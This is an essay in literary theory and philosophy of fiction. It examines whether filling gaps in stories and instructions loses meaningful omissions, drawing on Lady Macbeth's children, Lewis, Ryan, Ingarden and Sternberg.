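# The objection that filling gaps erases meaningful omissions in stories and instructions

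## What the objection says

The objection to filling gaps is that some omissions convey something, so supplying an answer destroys part of what the text conveyed. Among critics and philosophers of fiction, the stock example of a question that a story raises and never answers is how many children Lady Macbeth had. In the first act of Shakespeare's *Macbeth*, while pressing her husband to murder King Duncan, she tells him that she has nursed a child and knows how tender it is to love one, but no child of hers appears on stage. Readers constantly fill such gaps, mostly without noticing. So do translators, people who write summaries, and the language models that now do much of the translating and summarizing.

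Harland, in *So How Many Children Did Lady Macbeth Have?*, traces the question to nineteenth-century critics, who noticed that Lady Macbeth claims to have nursed a child although nobody in the play mentions a living son who might succeed Macbeth. L. C. Knights made the question famous in *How Many Children Had Lady Macbeth?* (1933), though he thought it silly. He attacked the assumption that Shakespeare was above all a creator of characters, and the related habit of treating those characters as real people whose lives continue after the play ends. One of his examples was the actress Ellen Terry, who had wondered in her lectures whether the Boy in *Henry V* learned his French from Prince Hal, from Falstaff or on campaign. Knights considered the most illustrious offender to be A. C. Bradley, whose *Shakespearean Tragedy* invited readers to conjecture where Hamlet was when his father died.

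Knights objected that a character is only an abstraction from the reader's whole response to the words, and that critics should study the words. He read *Macbeth* as a dramatic poem about evil, whose main themes are the reversal of values and unnatural disorder. He thought critics who pursue the characters' private histories lose this pattern of themes, and he called the loss "incalculable".

The essay hardly discusses the question in its title. Knights quotes the nursing speech once, as an example of the violent imagery surrounding the murder, and explains in his last sentence that the title slightly parodies the investigations he has in mind. The reviewer at Shakespeare Navigators, a university teaching site, warns students that they will find nothing in the essay about Lady Macbeth's children. The reviewer also complains, fairly, that Knights asks for a total emotional response to the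 play but leaves out the response to its characters.

Bradley was also less guilty of filling gaps than one might expect. Bradley (1904) did devote one note to whether Lady Macbeth really faints after the murder (he decided that she does) and part of another to the couple's ages, a discussion he admitted "tends to grow ludicrous". But he left the question of their children open. The child she nursed may be alive or dead, or may have had another father, and Macbeth may have had many children or none. "We cannot say," he wrote, "and it does not concern the play." He did think it mattered to the play that Macbeth looked forward to having a son, since otherwise Macbeth would have no reason to be bitter about holding a "barren sceptre" that will pass to Banquo's descendants.

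Knights thought the question foolish, and Bradley thought the answer didn't matter. The objection needs a third position, which neither man considered, that the question is reasonable but has no answer, and that the lack of an answer may be part of what the play conveys. *Macbeth* offers some support for this. Shakespeare's Globe (2023) points out that the play's language often refers to infancy, from pity as a "naked new-born babe" to the finger of a strangled baby in the witches' cauldron. Macbeth's hired killers murder Macduff's children, and Macbeth himself broods on heirs. In such a play, it may not be an oversight that the Macbeths' own child is mentioned once and never again. A reader can notice the omission only after wondering about the child, which is what Knights ridiculed.

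### Minimal departure

The objection has to allow readers to add something to a text, because nobody could read otherwise. The usual explanation comes from the narrative theorist Marie-Laure Ryan. Readers take a fictional world to be like the real one except where the text departs from it. Ryan (1980) named this rule in *The principle of minimal departure* and derived it from the philosopher David Lewis's work on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have been the case had things gone differently. Under this rule, Charles Bovary, the country doctor in Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*, has two legs. Ryan explains in *Possible Worlds and Cognition* that most people have two legs, and that Flaubert would have said so if he had meant Charles to have only one.

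The "except" matters as much as the rest of the rule. Bell and Ryan (2019), in their *Introduction* to a volume on possible worlds and narrative, give the example of a winged horse. Readers imagine that the horse can fly, because the text describes it that way, but they keep every other property of a horse and don't also imagine it breathing fire. The rule therefore applies to fantasy as much as to realism, and readers who follow it change only what the author has changed.

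Harland gives a small example of how much reading depends on this. In one sentence a light flashes in a woman's face; in the next, "she" gives a cry and tries to run. Readers assume that "she" is the same woman and that she tries to run because of the light. Neither sentence contains either fact, but without them the reader would have a flash and a cry and no incident connecting them. Ryan makes a similar point about motive. To understand why any character acts, even a troll or a Martian, readers have to assume from their own experience that the character has wants and tries to avoid harm. If they brought no such assumptions, they would have to imagine people and places out of nothing, which she regards as untenable.

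Ryan retells a comic episode from Cervantes in which Don Quixote refuses to fill a gap. An innkeeper asks whether he can pay for his night's lodging. Don Quixote has no money, because he has never read of a knight errant who carried any. The innkeeper answers that romance writers left money out because the need for it was too obvious to mention. Ryan sides with the innkeeper about his own inn, but she is less sure that he is right about the romances. She suggests that readers build the world of a romance partly from other romances, and that such a world may contain neither inns nor money. An author may omit something because everyone will assume it or because it has no place in the story, and readers can't tell which from the omission alone.

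Minimal departure also leaves some questions unsettled. Ryan's example is eye colour, because a world in which a character has blue eyes is no further from ours than one in which the character has brown eyes. The number of Lady Macbeth's children seems to be another example. Real women who have nursed a baby may have one child or nine, and some have outlived all their children, so knowledge of the real world barely narrows the answer.

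### Gaps, implicit truths and ambiguities

A *gap* is a question about a story or an instruction that the text doesn't answer, even by implication, such as how many children Lady Macbeth has. An *implicit truth* is something true in a story though never stated, such as that Lady Macbeth has given birth. She speaks only of nursing, but readers infer the birth by minimal departure, just as they infer that Charles Bovary has legs. Someone who writes in a study guide that she has borne a child doesn't fill a gap, because any competent reader has already inferred it.

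Fořt (2021), in *Narratives, Their Gaps and Worlds*, finds the same distinction in the work of the literary theorist Lubomír Doležel. For Doležel, a gap arises where the missing fact cannot be inferred from anything the author wrote, and readers cannot fill it. Readers do contribute a good deal to the sense of a work by recovering its implicit meaning. The distinction weakens the reply that all reading is gap-filling and so gap-filling cannot be a fault, because most of what readers supply is implicit meaning.

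An *ambiguity* is different again, because the text supports two or more definite readings. The play has one on the same subject. When Macduff learns that Macbeth has had his wife and children killed, Malcolm urges him to take comfort in revenge, and Macduff answers, "He has no children." Bradley recorded three interpretations, the first being that "he" is Malcolm, who has offered his comfort too readily. Knights thought "he" was Macbeth. A reader can find support in the scene for either reading, but not for the claim that Lady Macbeth had two children, or three. Filling a gap adds an answer like that, which the text does not support, whereas settling an ambiguity drops a reading that the text does support.

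A text can answer one question while leaving a closely related one open. If "he" in Macduff's line "He has no children" is Macbeth, then Macbeth has no living child by the fourth act. The reader still does not know how many children Lady Macbeth had, because hers may have died or, as Bradley allowed, may have been a former husband's.

### The argument

With those terms in place the objection runs as follows.

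1. Some questions about a story or an instruction have no answer in the text.
2. Some of these omissions are informative: the fact that the author left the question open itself tells the reader something.
3. Gap-filling puts a specific answer in the place of the omission.
4. Whoever receives the result cannot tell from it that the author left anything open.

Therefore gap-filling can lose part of what the text conveyed.

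The first premise is that texts leave some things unspecified. Theorists disagree over whether Lady Macbeth has a definite number of children that readers aren't told, or whether no such number exists in her world, but both sides grant that Shakespeare did not supply one. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni write in *Fictional Incompleteness* that works of fiction always leave such gaps, and that a reader who fills one does so without any authority. The premise also applies to instructions, where an omission may likewise be meaningful or not.

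The objection depends mostly on the second premise, which claims only that some omissions contribute to a text's meaning. Others probably don't, such as the colour of Lady Macbeth's eyes, which Shakespeare never gives. Doležel believed that some gaps do matter, and Bell and Ryan report his view that the play between blank and filled areas is part of a literary work's meaning.

The third and fourth are easiest to see in a made-up case. A writer retells *Macbeth* for schoolchildren and, to explain Lady Macbeth's hardness, gives her one son who died in infancy. This contradicts nothing in Shakespeare, and the dead son is among the possibilities that Bradley listed. But the writer has reduced a range of possibilities to one, and his pupils read about the son in the same tone as the dagger and the witches, with nothing to show that he invented the first and Shakespeare wrote the others. If it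 mattered in the original that this woman mentions a baby once, in order to imagine killing it, and that nobody ever learns what became of it, then the pupils have lost that, and they can't find out that they have lost it without reading the play. If the writer had given her grey eyes, he would also have invented something, but the pupils would have lost nothing unless her unstated eye colour told the audience something.

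Much of the objection depends on the fourth premise. If the reteller adds a note that Shakespeare never accounts for the child, the pupils get the reteller's guess and know that it is a guess. Similarly, someone who imagines a dead son while reading the play can look back and find that he made the son up, though he may never check. The objection applies most to people who get only the filled-in version, such as a reader who depends on a translation or someone who asks a language model about a book he has not read.

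The objection's conclusion is only that filling gaps can lose part of what a text conveyed. One informative omission, filled without notice, would be enough to establish this, but it would not show that such losses are common or large.

It also doesn't follow that an interpreter should leave gaps unfilled. The conclusion identifies a loss, but the four premises don't address what filling a gap achieves, which would have to be weighed against that loss before giving advice. Sometimes the interpreter has to fill the gap. A theatre company, for example, must cast a Lady Macbeth of some particular age. After working through the evidence for the Macbeths' ages, Bradley remarked that Shakespeare's own audience settled such mysteries with a glance at the actors. If Shakespeare's vagueness about their ages told his readers something, every production since the first has lost it, but that isn't a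 good reason to stop staging the play.

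## Whether fictional worlds are incomplete

The dispute over whether Lady Macbeth has a definite number of children is part of a wider dispute over whether fictional worlds are incomplete. A story is *incomplete* on some matter when neither a claim about it nor the denial of that claim is true in the story. If *Macbeth* is incomplete about the children, a critic who writes that she had two has invented something that isn't true in the play. If it is complete, the critic has guessed at a fact and may be right. The objection's first premise seems to hold either way, but what is wrong with answering a question the text leaves open depends on whether the story's world is incomplete.

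### Ingarden's table

The Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden made the best-known early case for incompleteness in 1931. He held that the people and things in a literary work always have *spots of indeterminacy*, respects in which the author's sentences leave them undetermined. Rossholm (2013), in *Bidrag till en fiktionologisk epistemologi*, retells Ingarden's example of a table in an imaginary novel. The novelist never mentions what the table is made of, so on Ingarden's view it isn't made of any particular material. A real table must be made of some particular material, even if nobody knows which.

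A longer description would not fix this. In *Challenging Ingarden's "radical" distinction between the real and the literary*, Williams (2020) summarizes the contrast between real objects, which have infinitely many attributes, all of them determined, and literary objects, which have a limited number of attributes and infinitely many spots of indeterminacy. A novelist who adds that the table is birch still hasn't given its weight or the age of the tree, and there will always be more details left to specify.

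In *The Literary Work of Art*, Ingarden compared the world of a story to a region partly lit by a beam of light, the rest of which "disappears in an indeterminate cloud but is still there in its indeterminacy". The comparison is slightly awkward for him, because objects outside a real beam are as definite as those inside it. He needs the cloud to make the unlit part indefinite in itself, not merely unseen.

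The table is also a problem for Ingarden. Readers want to say that it is made of something, since tables are, but he denies that it is made of any particular material. That seems to leave him with a table unlike any the novelist could have had in mind.

### The hairs on Holmes's head

David Lewis, whose work on counterfactuals lay behind minimal departure, found a way to keep the gap without the odd table. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) proposed that a claim is true in a story if it is true in the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and which otherwise differ least from ours. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, so in each one every claim is either true or false. Many such worlds fit any one story.

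In simplified form, a claim is true in a story if it holds in every world compatible with the story, and its denial is true if the claim fails in every such world. If the claim holds in some of these worlds and fails in others, neither it nor its denial is true in the story, and the story is incomplete on that point.

Lewis asked whether Sherlock Holmes has an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he first meets Watson, in *A Study in Scarlet*. He thought it absurd to suppose that this question had an answer, and he thought the same about Inspector Lestrade's blood type. Nothing Conan Doyle wrote rules out a world where Holmes has 100,000 hairs at that moment, or one where he has 100,001. It is true in the story that the number is odd or even, because that holds in every world compatible with the novel. But it isn't true in the story that the number is odd, because that fails in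 the first world, or that it is even, because that fails in the second. Blumberg and Holguín (2024), in *Fictional Reality*, quote Lewis's passage to disagree with it, for reasons discussed below.

On this account, Holmes has either an odd or an even number of hairs in every world compatible with the stories. The fiction is incomplete because there are many such worlds, each with its own fully detailed Holmes, and they differ in details like this. The account also handles Ingarden's table better. The table is birch in some of the worlds compatible with the novel and pine in others, so it is true in the novel that the table is made of something, but not that it is made of any particular material.

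A gap differs from a contradiction, and Lewis's treatment of contradictions shows how. Conan Doyle put Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested dividing an inconsistent story into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. On this method, it is true that Watson has a wound in the shoulder and true that he has one in the leg, but not true that he has both, since he only ever had one wound. Holmes's hairs are a gap because an "or" statement about them is true though neither half of it is. The location of Watson's wound is not a gap, because Conan Doyle gave two answers to the question.

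### How much the real world settles

Lewis's analysis also accounts for implicit truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example of Holmes's liver, which Conan Doyle never mentions. A world where a Victorian detective lives without a liver is much further from ours than a world where he has one, so it is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver. It isn't true in them that his liver is average in size, because worlds where it is somewhat larger or smaller are just as close.

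How many questions a story leaves open depends on what the analysis takes as background. In one of Lewis's two versions, the background is the real world, minus whatever conflicts with the story. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, then in this version it is also true in the Holmes stories that he did, because nothing in them conflicts with it. The number of hairs on Holmes's head would still be open.

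In Lewis's other version, the background is what people in the author's community openly believed. The exact number of Napoleon's hairs is then a gap, since no Victorian had a view about it. But in a typical Victorian novel it is true that God exists, even if the author never raises the matter, because belief in God was widespread and open in Victorian England. So the same question about the same text can have an answer on one version and none on the other.

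The philosopher Stacie Friend accepts the result about Napoleon. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, she defends what she calls the Reality Assumption, that everything really true is also true in the story unless the work excludes it. This is how readers know that Voltaire's Candide has blood in his veins and not oatmeal. She grants that the truths in a story then include countless facts that neither its author nor its readers could ever consider, but she doesn't regard this as a reason to give up the assumption.

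In his first version, Lewis asks what the world would be like if the story were fact, which is a hopeless question for some stories. In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, intelligent mice built the earth as a supercomputer, and it would be rash to say what human psychology would be like in such a world. Friend instead starts from everything that is true and removes only what the book excludes, so readers drop their beliefs about how planets form but keep their beliefs about how frightened people behave.

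Even so, Friend's assumption leaves gaps. She counts something as true in a story if a reader would have to imagine it when the question came up and he had to choose. A reader who is asked whether Gulliver has internal organs has to imagine that Gulliver does. But he has no obligation either way if asked whether Gulliver's eyes are blue, because as far as Friend knows Swift never gave their colour, and the facts about human beings don't supply one.

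Her assumption might help more with the question of Lady Macbeth's children. The historical Macbeth's wife, Gruoch, had a son called Lulach by an earlier husband. If Shakespeare's character is that woman, and if nothing in the play excludes the boy, then it is true in *Macbeth* that she has borne at least one son and that Macbeth was not his father. Both conditions are open to argument, and few theatregoers have heard of Lulach. Still, knowledge of the real world can narrow the gap, at least for a reader who thinks the play is about real people, though it leaves open whether she had other children.

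### Doležel and Pavel against Ryan

Literary theorists adopted the idea of possible worlds but disagreed about what follows from it. Doležel held that fictional worlds are themselves incomplete, because an author makes such a world by writing it. Thomas Pavel also treated fictional worlds as incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1986 book as an attempt to make literal sense of talk about fictional worlds, which most philosophers treat with skepticism. They prefer to think of a story's "world" as a set of truths or, like Lewis, as a set of many possible worlds.

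Ryan started from the same theory of possible worlds and, as Rossholm reports, argued that the thesis of incompleteness does not hold in general. In her account, readers treat a story's world as complete. They assume Lady Macbeth has a whole past, as a real stranger would, and treat what Shakespeare left out as information they lack. Even when they can't infer the colour of a character's eyes from minimal departure, they still assume the eyes have a colour.

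The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because Doležel's claim is about what an author has made and Ryan's is about how readers behave while absorbed in it. Someone can know that Shakespeare never specified how many children Lady Macbeth had and still, during a performance, think of her as having had a definite number.

The objection fits Doležel's view that the gaps are in the fictional world itself, but it also depends on Ryan's view that audiences imagine characters as complete people. If audiences experienced Lady Macbeth as a figure with parts missing, they would have no reason to wonder about her child and would not notice the omission.

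### One world that settles everything

Blumberg and Holguín go much further than Ryan. They argue that there is an answer to how many hairs Holmes has, and to every other precise question about an ordinary story, although not even the author can know these answers.

Blumberg and Holguín's main example is the last episode of the American television series *JAG*. Two officers, Mac and Harm, are engaged but have postings in different countries. They agree that one of them will resign and follow the other, and their friend Bud tosses a fair coin to decide which. If it lands heads, Mac will join Harm, and if tails, Harm will join Mac. The series ends with the coin in the air. Blumberg and Holguín assume that the writers never decided how it landed.

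They then ask what a viewer can sensibly say. He can't say he knows whether the coin landed heads, or that he is sure it did. But he can wonder whether it did, hope that it did, and put the probability at one half. If the coin had been weighted two to one towards heads, he could say he thinks it landed heads. He can't say he *wishes* it had landed heads, because wishing in that sense requires him to be sure it didn't. People talk the same way about a real coin that has rolled under a cupboard.

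Lewis's analysis seems to predict instead that a viewer who has seen the episode should stop wondering whether the coin landed heads. On that analysis, it isn't true in *JAG* that the coin landed heads, because it lands tails in some of the compatible worlds. The viewer can work this out, and once he knows the claim isn't true, he should give it a probability of zero.

To fit the way people talk, Blumberg and Holguín need a principle that Lewis rejects: if *p* is not true in a story, then not-*p* is true in it. This implies that exactly one world counts as the world of the story. If there were two, they would differ over something, such as whether Bud's coin landed heads. Then it would not be true in the story that the coin landed heads, nor that it didn't, because neither holds in both worlds. The principle forbids that combination. Since a possible world is complete, the story's single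 world settles how Bud's coin landed, the day of the week on which Hamlet was born, and whether the number of hairs on Holmes's head is odd.

Blumberg and Holguín pick out that world from the others that fit the text as the one that would have been real if everything knowably true in the story had actually been true. They compare the case to a real coin that nobody tossed. People wonder whether it would have landed heads, and give that a probability of one half, as they do with Bud's. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, Blumberg and Holguín hold that one answer is true of the untossed coin, though no physical fact favours either. The choice between equally good worlds is then arbitrary, which would explain why nobody can know the result. They admit that this idea "takes some getting used to".

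One of several possible replies is that the claim about Bud's coin is undefined in the story rather than false, like a claim about the present king of France, who doesn't exist. But it sounds odd to wonder whether the king of France is happy if you know there isn't one, and it doesn't sound odd to wonder about the coin.

Another reply is that a friend could correct the viewer by telling him that the writers left the matter open and there is no fact about it. Blumberg and Holguín answer that "fact of the matter" is a semi-technical phrase, and that they trust the viewer's wondering more than the friend's theory. This seems too quick, because people who have never read any philosophy also come out of films saying that there isn't an answer, and such ordinary talk about fiction counts against Blumberg and Holguín's view.

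Blumberg and Holguín concede more to a third reply, that an author could write of a red cube that is neither scarlet nor not scarlet and really mean it. They doubt that anyone has written such a story, but if one exists, they would be willing to restrict their principle to stories without such statements.

The strongest reply to their case comes from Lewis, though he was not writing about this problem. In his postscripts, he describes storytelling as a game of make-believe in which the storyteller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. People who learn only part of a history wonder about the rest. An audience playing this game would therefore be expected to wonder, hope and estimate chances without claiming knowledge, whether or not anything settles how the coin landed. This is the whole pattern that Blumberg and Holguín found, and explaining it requires only that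 viewers treat the world of *JAG* as full, as Ryan says they do.

Blumberg and Holguín say their argument is conditional: if people are not systematically mistaken in these judgements, the facts exist. But a viewer who wonders within a game of make-believe isn't making a mistake, so a defender of the make-believe account can accept his judgements and still deny that the facts exist.

*Country Living* later reported that another series, *NCIS: LA*, would reveal who had won the toss, which complicates the example. Some viewers who wondered about the coin in the meantime may have been wondering what the writers would decide, which is an ordinary question about living people. Nobody expects a sequel to reveal how many hairs Holmes had, and it is harder to find anyone who wonders about that.

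### Rossholm's charge of confusion

Rossholm also thinks that most fictional worlds are complete. He argues that theorists who call such worlds incomplete have usually confused what exists with what can be known.

Rossholm borrows an example from the philosopher Petr Kotatko. Balzac never mentions the condition of Madame d'Espard's gall bladder in *Splendeurs et misères des courtisanes*, and nothing in the novel or its background implies anything about it. According to the thesis of incompleteness, her gall bladder is neither in good condition nor not in good condition. Kotatko remarked that a novel full of such bizarre creatures would belong to a different genre from scenes of Parisian life. Rossholm agrees, and holds that only readers' knowledge of Madame d'Espard is incomplete.

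Rossholm suggests that fiction itself makes it easy to think, mistakenly, that fictional worlds are incomplete. If a historian mentions a table without naming the wood, a furniture maker's bill may later show that it was birch. No such evidence can turn up for the table in Ingarden's novel. Readers accept a statement about a fictional table only because it is in the book, so understanding the book and knowing what is true in the story are nearly the same. When readers can learn nothing more about the table, they can easily conclude that there are no more facts about it.

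This is a good explanation of how someone might come to believe in Ingarden's table, but it is less effective against Lewis. In every world compatible with Balzac's novel, Madame d'Espard's gall bladder is either in good condition or not, so Lewis's analysis contains no bizarre creatures. Kotatko also argues that a modern doctor with an ultrasound machine could have examined her and made a diagnosis. Lewis could agree, since in each compatible world where a competent doctor examines her, the doctor gets a result, which is good in some of those worlds and bad in others. So it may be true in the novel that an examination would settle the matter, even though there is no particular result that it would give. To conclude that there is a definite fact about the gall bladder, Kotatko and Rossholm would need the assumption that Blumberg and Holguín borrow from Stalnaker, that one of the possible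 results is the one that would have occurred.

Rossholm makes an exception for some modern fiction, such as Kafka's *The Trial*. No official performs an arrest in the first chapter, although readers and most critics agree that officials arrest Josef K. there. One official merely exclaims that K. is under arrest, as if it had already happened. Similarly, most commentators call K.'s death at the end an execution, but Doležel pointed to signs that it is plain butchery. Rossholm thinks that no investigation, even an imaginary one, could establish whether K. was under arrest, any more than one could establish whether a man with thinning hair is bald. In this case he is willing to say that K. is neither arrested nor not arrested, though he adds that one could equally call the word "arrest" vague in the world of the novel.

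A test from Blumberg and Holguín supports him. They observe that "yes and no" is a sensible answer when someone asks whether a borderline case is bald, but a bizarre one to whether Holmes has an even number of hairs. "Yes and no" would be quite a good answer if a friend who hadn't read *The Trial* asked whether the authorities arrest Josef K., but useless if the friend asked how many children Lady Macbeth had.

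### What is wrong with a confident answer

The first premise is compatible with all of these theories, because it is about the text. Blumberg and Holguín believe that Lady Macbeth has an exact number of children, but they would still say that no study of the play could reveal it. The theories differ, however, on what a person does wrong when he supplies an answer, like the writer in the previous section who gave her one son, dead in infancy, in a retelling for schoolchildren.

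For Ingarden and Doležel, the writer has added something to the world of the story. For Lewis, what he tells the pupils isn't true in *Macbeth*, because it is false in many of the worlds compatible with the play. If Blumberg and Holguín are right, it may be true, because the one world that counts may happen to contain that one dead boy. But the writer has no way of knowing this, so he shouldn't tell the pupils about the boy as he tells them about the dagger. Similarly, a man who announces that the coin under the cupboard is showing heads, without being able to know it, has done something wrong even if it is. For the same reason, the writer isn't excused by Rossholm's view that usually only readers' knowledge is incomplete.

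The difference matters more for cautious answers. If there are unknowable facts about a fictional world, some opinions about them can be better than others. Blumberg and Holguín think Elizabeth Bennet, in *Pride and Prejudice*, is more likely to die in her seventies than to live to 110. By the same reasoning, a study guide could say that Lady Macbeth probably had fewer than ten children. Lewis's analysis, taken strictly, does not support this "probably", because a reader who knows that the play leaves the matter open knows that neither answer is true in it. The make-believe account can allow the "probably" as part of the game.

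*The Trial* requires a stricter standard. If Rossholm is right about the novel, a summary stating flatly that the authorities arrest K. cannot be true even by luck, because the fictional world contains no definite fact on the matter.

Instructions, which the premise also covers, don't raise the question of a fictional world. Nobody can find out what the table in Ingarden's example is made of, because the novelist never thought about it. But a customer who orders a table and forgets to name the wood may well have one in mind, and the carpenter can ask him.

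## What makes an omission informative

The objection's second premise is that some omissions are informative. All writing is selective, as Teeter (2020) points out, and leaves out almost everything, so an omission isn't informative merely because it exists. Shakespeare left out the colour of Lady Macbeth's eyes, what she gave Duncan for supper, and what became of the child she nursed. If only the last of these omissions matters, something must distinguish it from the other two.

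### What a text states, implies and leaves empty

Doležel held that fictional worlds are themselves incomplete. He called the wording of a text its *texture* and sorted the contents of a fictional world by the texture behind them. In the passages Fořt quotes, an author creates a fictional fact by stating it in explicit texture, if readers have reason to trust the speaker. For example, it is a fact that Lady Macbeth nursed a child, if the audience believes her when she says so. Other facts are only implied by the wording, such as that she gave birth. Where the author neither states nor implies anything, which Doležel called *zero texture*, the fictional world has a gap.

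Every fictional text has all three, but authors mix them in different proportions, and Doležel treated the mixture as a matter of style. He called it *saturation* and defined it as the ratio between the facts and the gaps in a fictional world (quoted in Ghayadh, 2026, *Examining Conceptual Variations of Narrative Gaps*). Nobody could calculate this ratio for a whole novel because, as Ingarden saw, the gaps have no limit. It makes sense only for a limited set of questions, such as how many of the named characters' faces are described.

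Even a short passage can have different ratios for different kinds of question. Ghayadh's example of high saturation comes from Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury*, where the servant Dilsey clears the breakfast things, eats, cleans the kitchen, hangs up her apron and goes to the foot of the stairs to listen. Faulkner puts every movement in its time and place, but these sentences contain nothing about what Dilsey is thinking.

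This helps with the second premise, because it suggests comparing each omission with what the author usually includes. Fořt points out that Gregor Samsa, who wakes as a gigantic insect in Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, shows no surprise and never considers whether the change might be reversible. A reader could put this down to style if the story seldom reported thoughts, but Kafka reports Gregor's at length, including his worry about having missed his train, and leaves out the one that anybody would expect. Genre matters too, and Fořt separates gaps that a genre has made familiar from those that belong to one author and surprise readers. For example, readers of fairy tales don't expect a king to have a surname.

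Doležel's division still doesn't identify which gaps matter. Ryan, summarizing his position, concludes from it that asking how many children Lady Macbeth had is a waste of time, because Shakespeare never specified the number. That follows only if readers ask solely to get a number, but they may also ask to find out that there isn't one.

### Omitted for interest, or for lack of it

In *A Poética da Narrativa Bíblica*, the Portuguese translation of his book on narrative in the Hebrew Bible, Sternberg sorts omissions more directly. He calls an omission a gap if the narrator makes it for the sake of interest, and a blank if the narrator makes it for lack of interest. On his account, readers must at least try to resolve gaps, but they can ignore blanks without loss and should do so to follow the story.

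Sternberg's test case is King David's affair with Bathsheba. She becomes pregnant while her husband Uriah is away at war. David calls Uriah home, fails to get him to sleep with Bathsheba, and sends him back with orders to the general, Joab, that will get Uriah killed. Sternberg lists some questions that the narrator doesn't answer. Why did David have Uriah killed? When did he think of it? Why was Bathsheba so ready to commit adultery? How long did Joab take to carry out the order? What colour were the messenger's eyes? Sternberg expects everyone to agree that the questions are in decreasing order of importance, and asks what that agreement rests on, since the text leaves out all of the answers.

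Sternberg admits that no formal mark distinguishes gaps from blanks, and that readers may disagree about which is which. He says historians tend to turn blanks into gaps because they are trained to extract information from documents. But he offers several signs that an omission matters.

One sign that an omission is informative is that the narrator supplies the missing information later. Samson, born to free Israel from the Philistines, wants to marry a Philistine woman, and the narrator waits until his parents have objected to reveal that God was looking for a quarrel with the Philistines. The late answer shows that the question was worth asking. As "gap" is defined for the objection, the finished story has no gap here, because it answers the question. Segal (2025), in *How Stories Work by Manipulating What We Don't Know*, defends Sternberg's wider use of "gap" because such delays produce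 much of a story's suspense and surprise.

Another sign is that a character asks the question himself. David asks Uriah why he hasn't gone home to his wife. Uriah replies that he couldn't while the Ark and the army are in the field, which leaves readers less certain whether he knows about the affair. A third sign is a clash between neighbouring passages, as when Jacob bargains for Rachel and wakes up beside her sister Leah. Readers look for a way to reconcile the passages, and here the explanation is that Laban substituted Leah for Rachel in the dark.

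These signs matter most for questions that the narrator never answers. Sternberg says that the context must support such an omission, or nothing distinguishes it from a blank. His strongest example is the story of Gibeah in the Book of Judges. A travelling Levite saves himself from a mob by handing over his concubine, whom the men rape all night. In the morning he finds her lying at the door and tells her to get up, but she doesn't answer. He takes her home, cuts her body into twelve pieces and sends them throughout Israel. The narrator never reveals when she died, so readers can't tell whether the townsmen killed her or the Levite did when he cut her up. Sternberg thinks the narrator left this open to keep readers from clearly separating the townsmen's guilt from the Levite's.

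The Hebrew text of Judges doesn't say whether the woman was dead when the Levite, her husband, spoke to her. This omission is informative because it leaves open whether he killed her. The ancient Greek translation adds that she was already dead. Unless the translators had a Hebrew text with those words, they cleared him of killing her, and their readers had no way of knowing that the Hebrew leaves his guilt open.

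Sternberg's signs give moderate support for treating the silence about Lady Macbeth's child as a meaningful omission. She speaks of having nursed a child, yet Macbeth complains that he has no heir. But Shakespeare never resolves this conflict, and no character asks her about the child. The closest anyone comes to raising the subject is Macduff's "He has no children", which may not refer to Macbeth.

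An omission can matter even when the author says it doesn't. The narrator of Fielding's *Tom Jones* announces that he will skip the years in which nothing happened, which he calls "blanks in the grand lottery of time". Toker (1994), in *If Everything Else Fails, Read the Instructions*, observes that Fielding makes readers feel they could easily imagine whatever he leaves out. They eventually discover that all kinds of things have happened offstage that they could not have imagined.

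### How likely a silence is to be deliberate

Sternberg's signs are a matter of judgement, but simple arithmetic shows why the missing child looks more significant than the missing eye colour. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 5% of novelists mean to withhold a certain detail about the narrator, and always do. The others have no such plan but sometimes leave the detail out by chance, at a rate *c*. The probability that a given silence is deliberate is then

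0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × *c*).

If the detail is the narrator's sex, *c* will be low, because in English a stray "he" or "Mrs" soon gives it away. Out of 1,000 novelists, 50 withhold the narrator's sex on purpose. If *c* is 2%, 19 of the other 950 happen never to mention it. So when a novel never reveals the narrator's sex, the chance that the omission is deliberate is 50 in 69, or about 72%.

If the detail is the narrator's eye colour, *c* will be much higher, because many novelists never think of it. If *c* is 60%, 570 of the 950 leave it out by chance. The same 50 novelists still withhold it on purpose, but they are now 50 of the 620 who omit it, or about 8%. The omission is weaker evidence of intent because so many more authors leave the detail out by chance.

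The arithmetic also shows what Sternberg's signs contribute. Suppose half of the novelists who deliberately withhold the eye colour have another character ask about it and get no answer, and only 1% of those who omit it by chance do the same. That leaves 25 deliberate cases and about 6 accidental ones, so the probability that the omission is deliberate rises from 8% to roughly 81%. The absence of a detail that authors usually omit for no reason can become significant if somebody in the story draws attention to it.

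Nobody has counted how often such omissions occur, and the rate depends on which texts the reader compares. Lady Macbeth's child looks like a rare sort of omission compared with modern novels, where a baby mentioned by its mother usually has some further history. Shakespeare was more careless about relatives. In *The Tempest*, Ferdinand says that the Duke of Milan's "brave son" was lost in the shipwreck, and nobody in the play mentions this son again. If Shakespeare often dropped relatives like this, the silence about the Macbeths' child is weaker evidence that he intended it than it seems, though the imagery of infants in *Macbeth* is still evidence that he did.

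The 5% is the share of authors who mean to withhold a particular detail, and it applies only if that detail was chosen before the reader opened the book. A critic who searches hundreds of details for a suspicious omission will find some that arose by chance, and the starting figure for a detail chosen that way should be much lower. If one author in a thousand means to withhold it, the probability that the omission is deliberate is only about 5%, even with an accidental omission rate of 2%.

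A reader who correctly concludes that an omission is deliberate still doesn't know what it means. A novelist may hide the narrator's sex to prepare a surprise, to make readers notice their own assumptions, or to win a bet with a friend who said it couldn't be done.

### Omissions that nobody intended

A more serious limit is that the calculation treats "deliberate" as if it meant "informative". Segal's summary of Sternberg does something similar when it contrasts omissions that an author arranges on purpose and that are crucial to the story with those that result inevitably from selection and are incidental at best. But an author can leave something out on purpose because it bores him, and a reader can still learn a good deal from an omission that nobody planned.

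A novelist of the 1850s might name every guest at a dinner and none of the servants, perhaps without noticing. A reader today can learn from the omission whom the novelist, and probably his first readers, thought worth naming. An adapter who names the servants removes that information from the story without changing anything the novelist meant to communicate.

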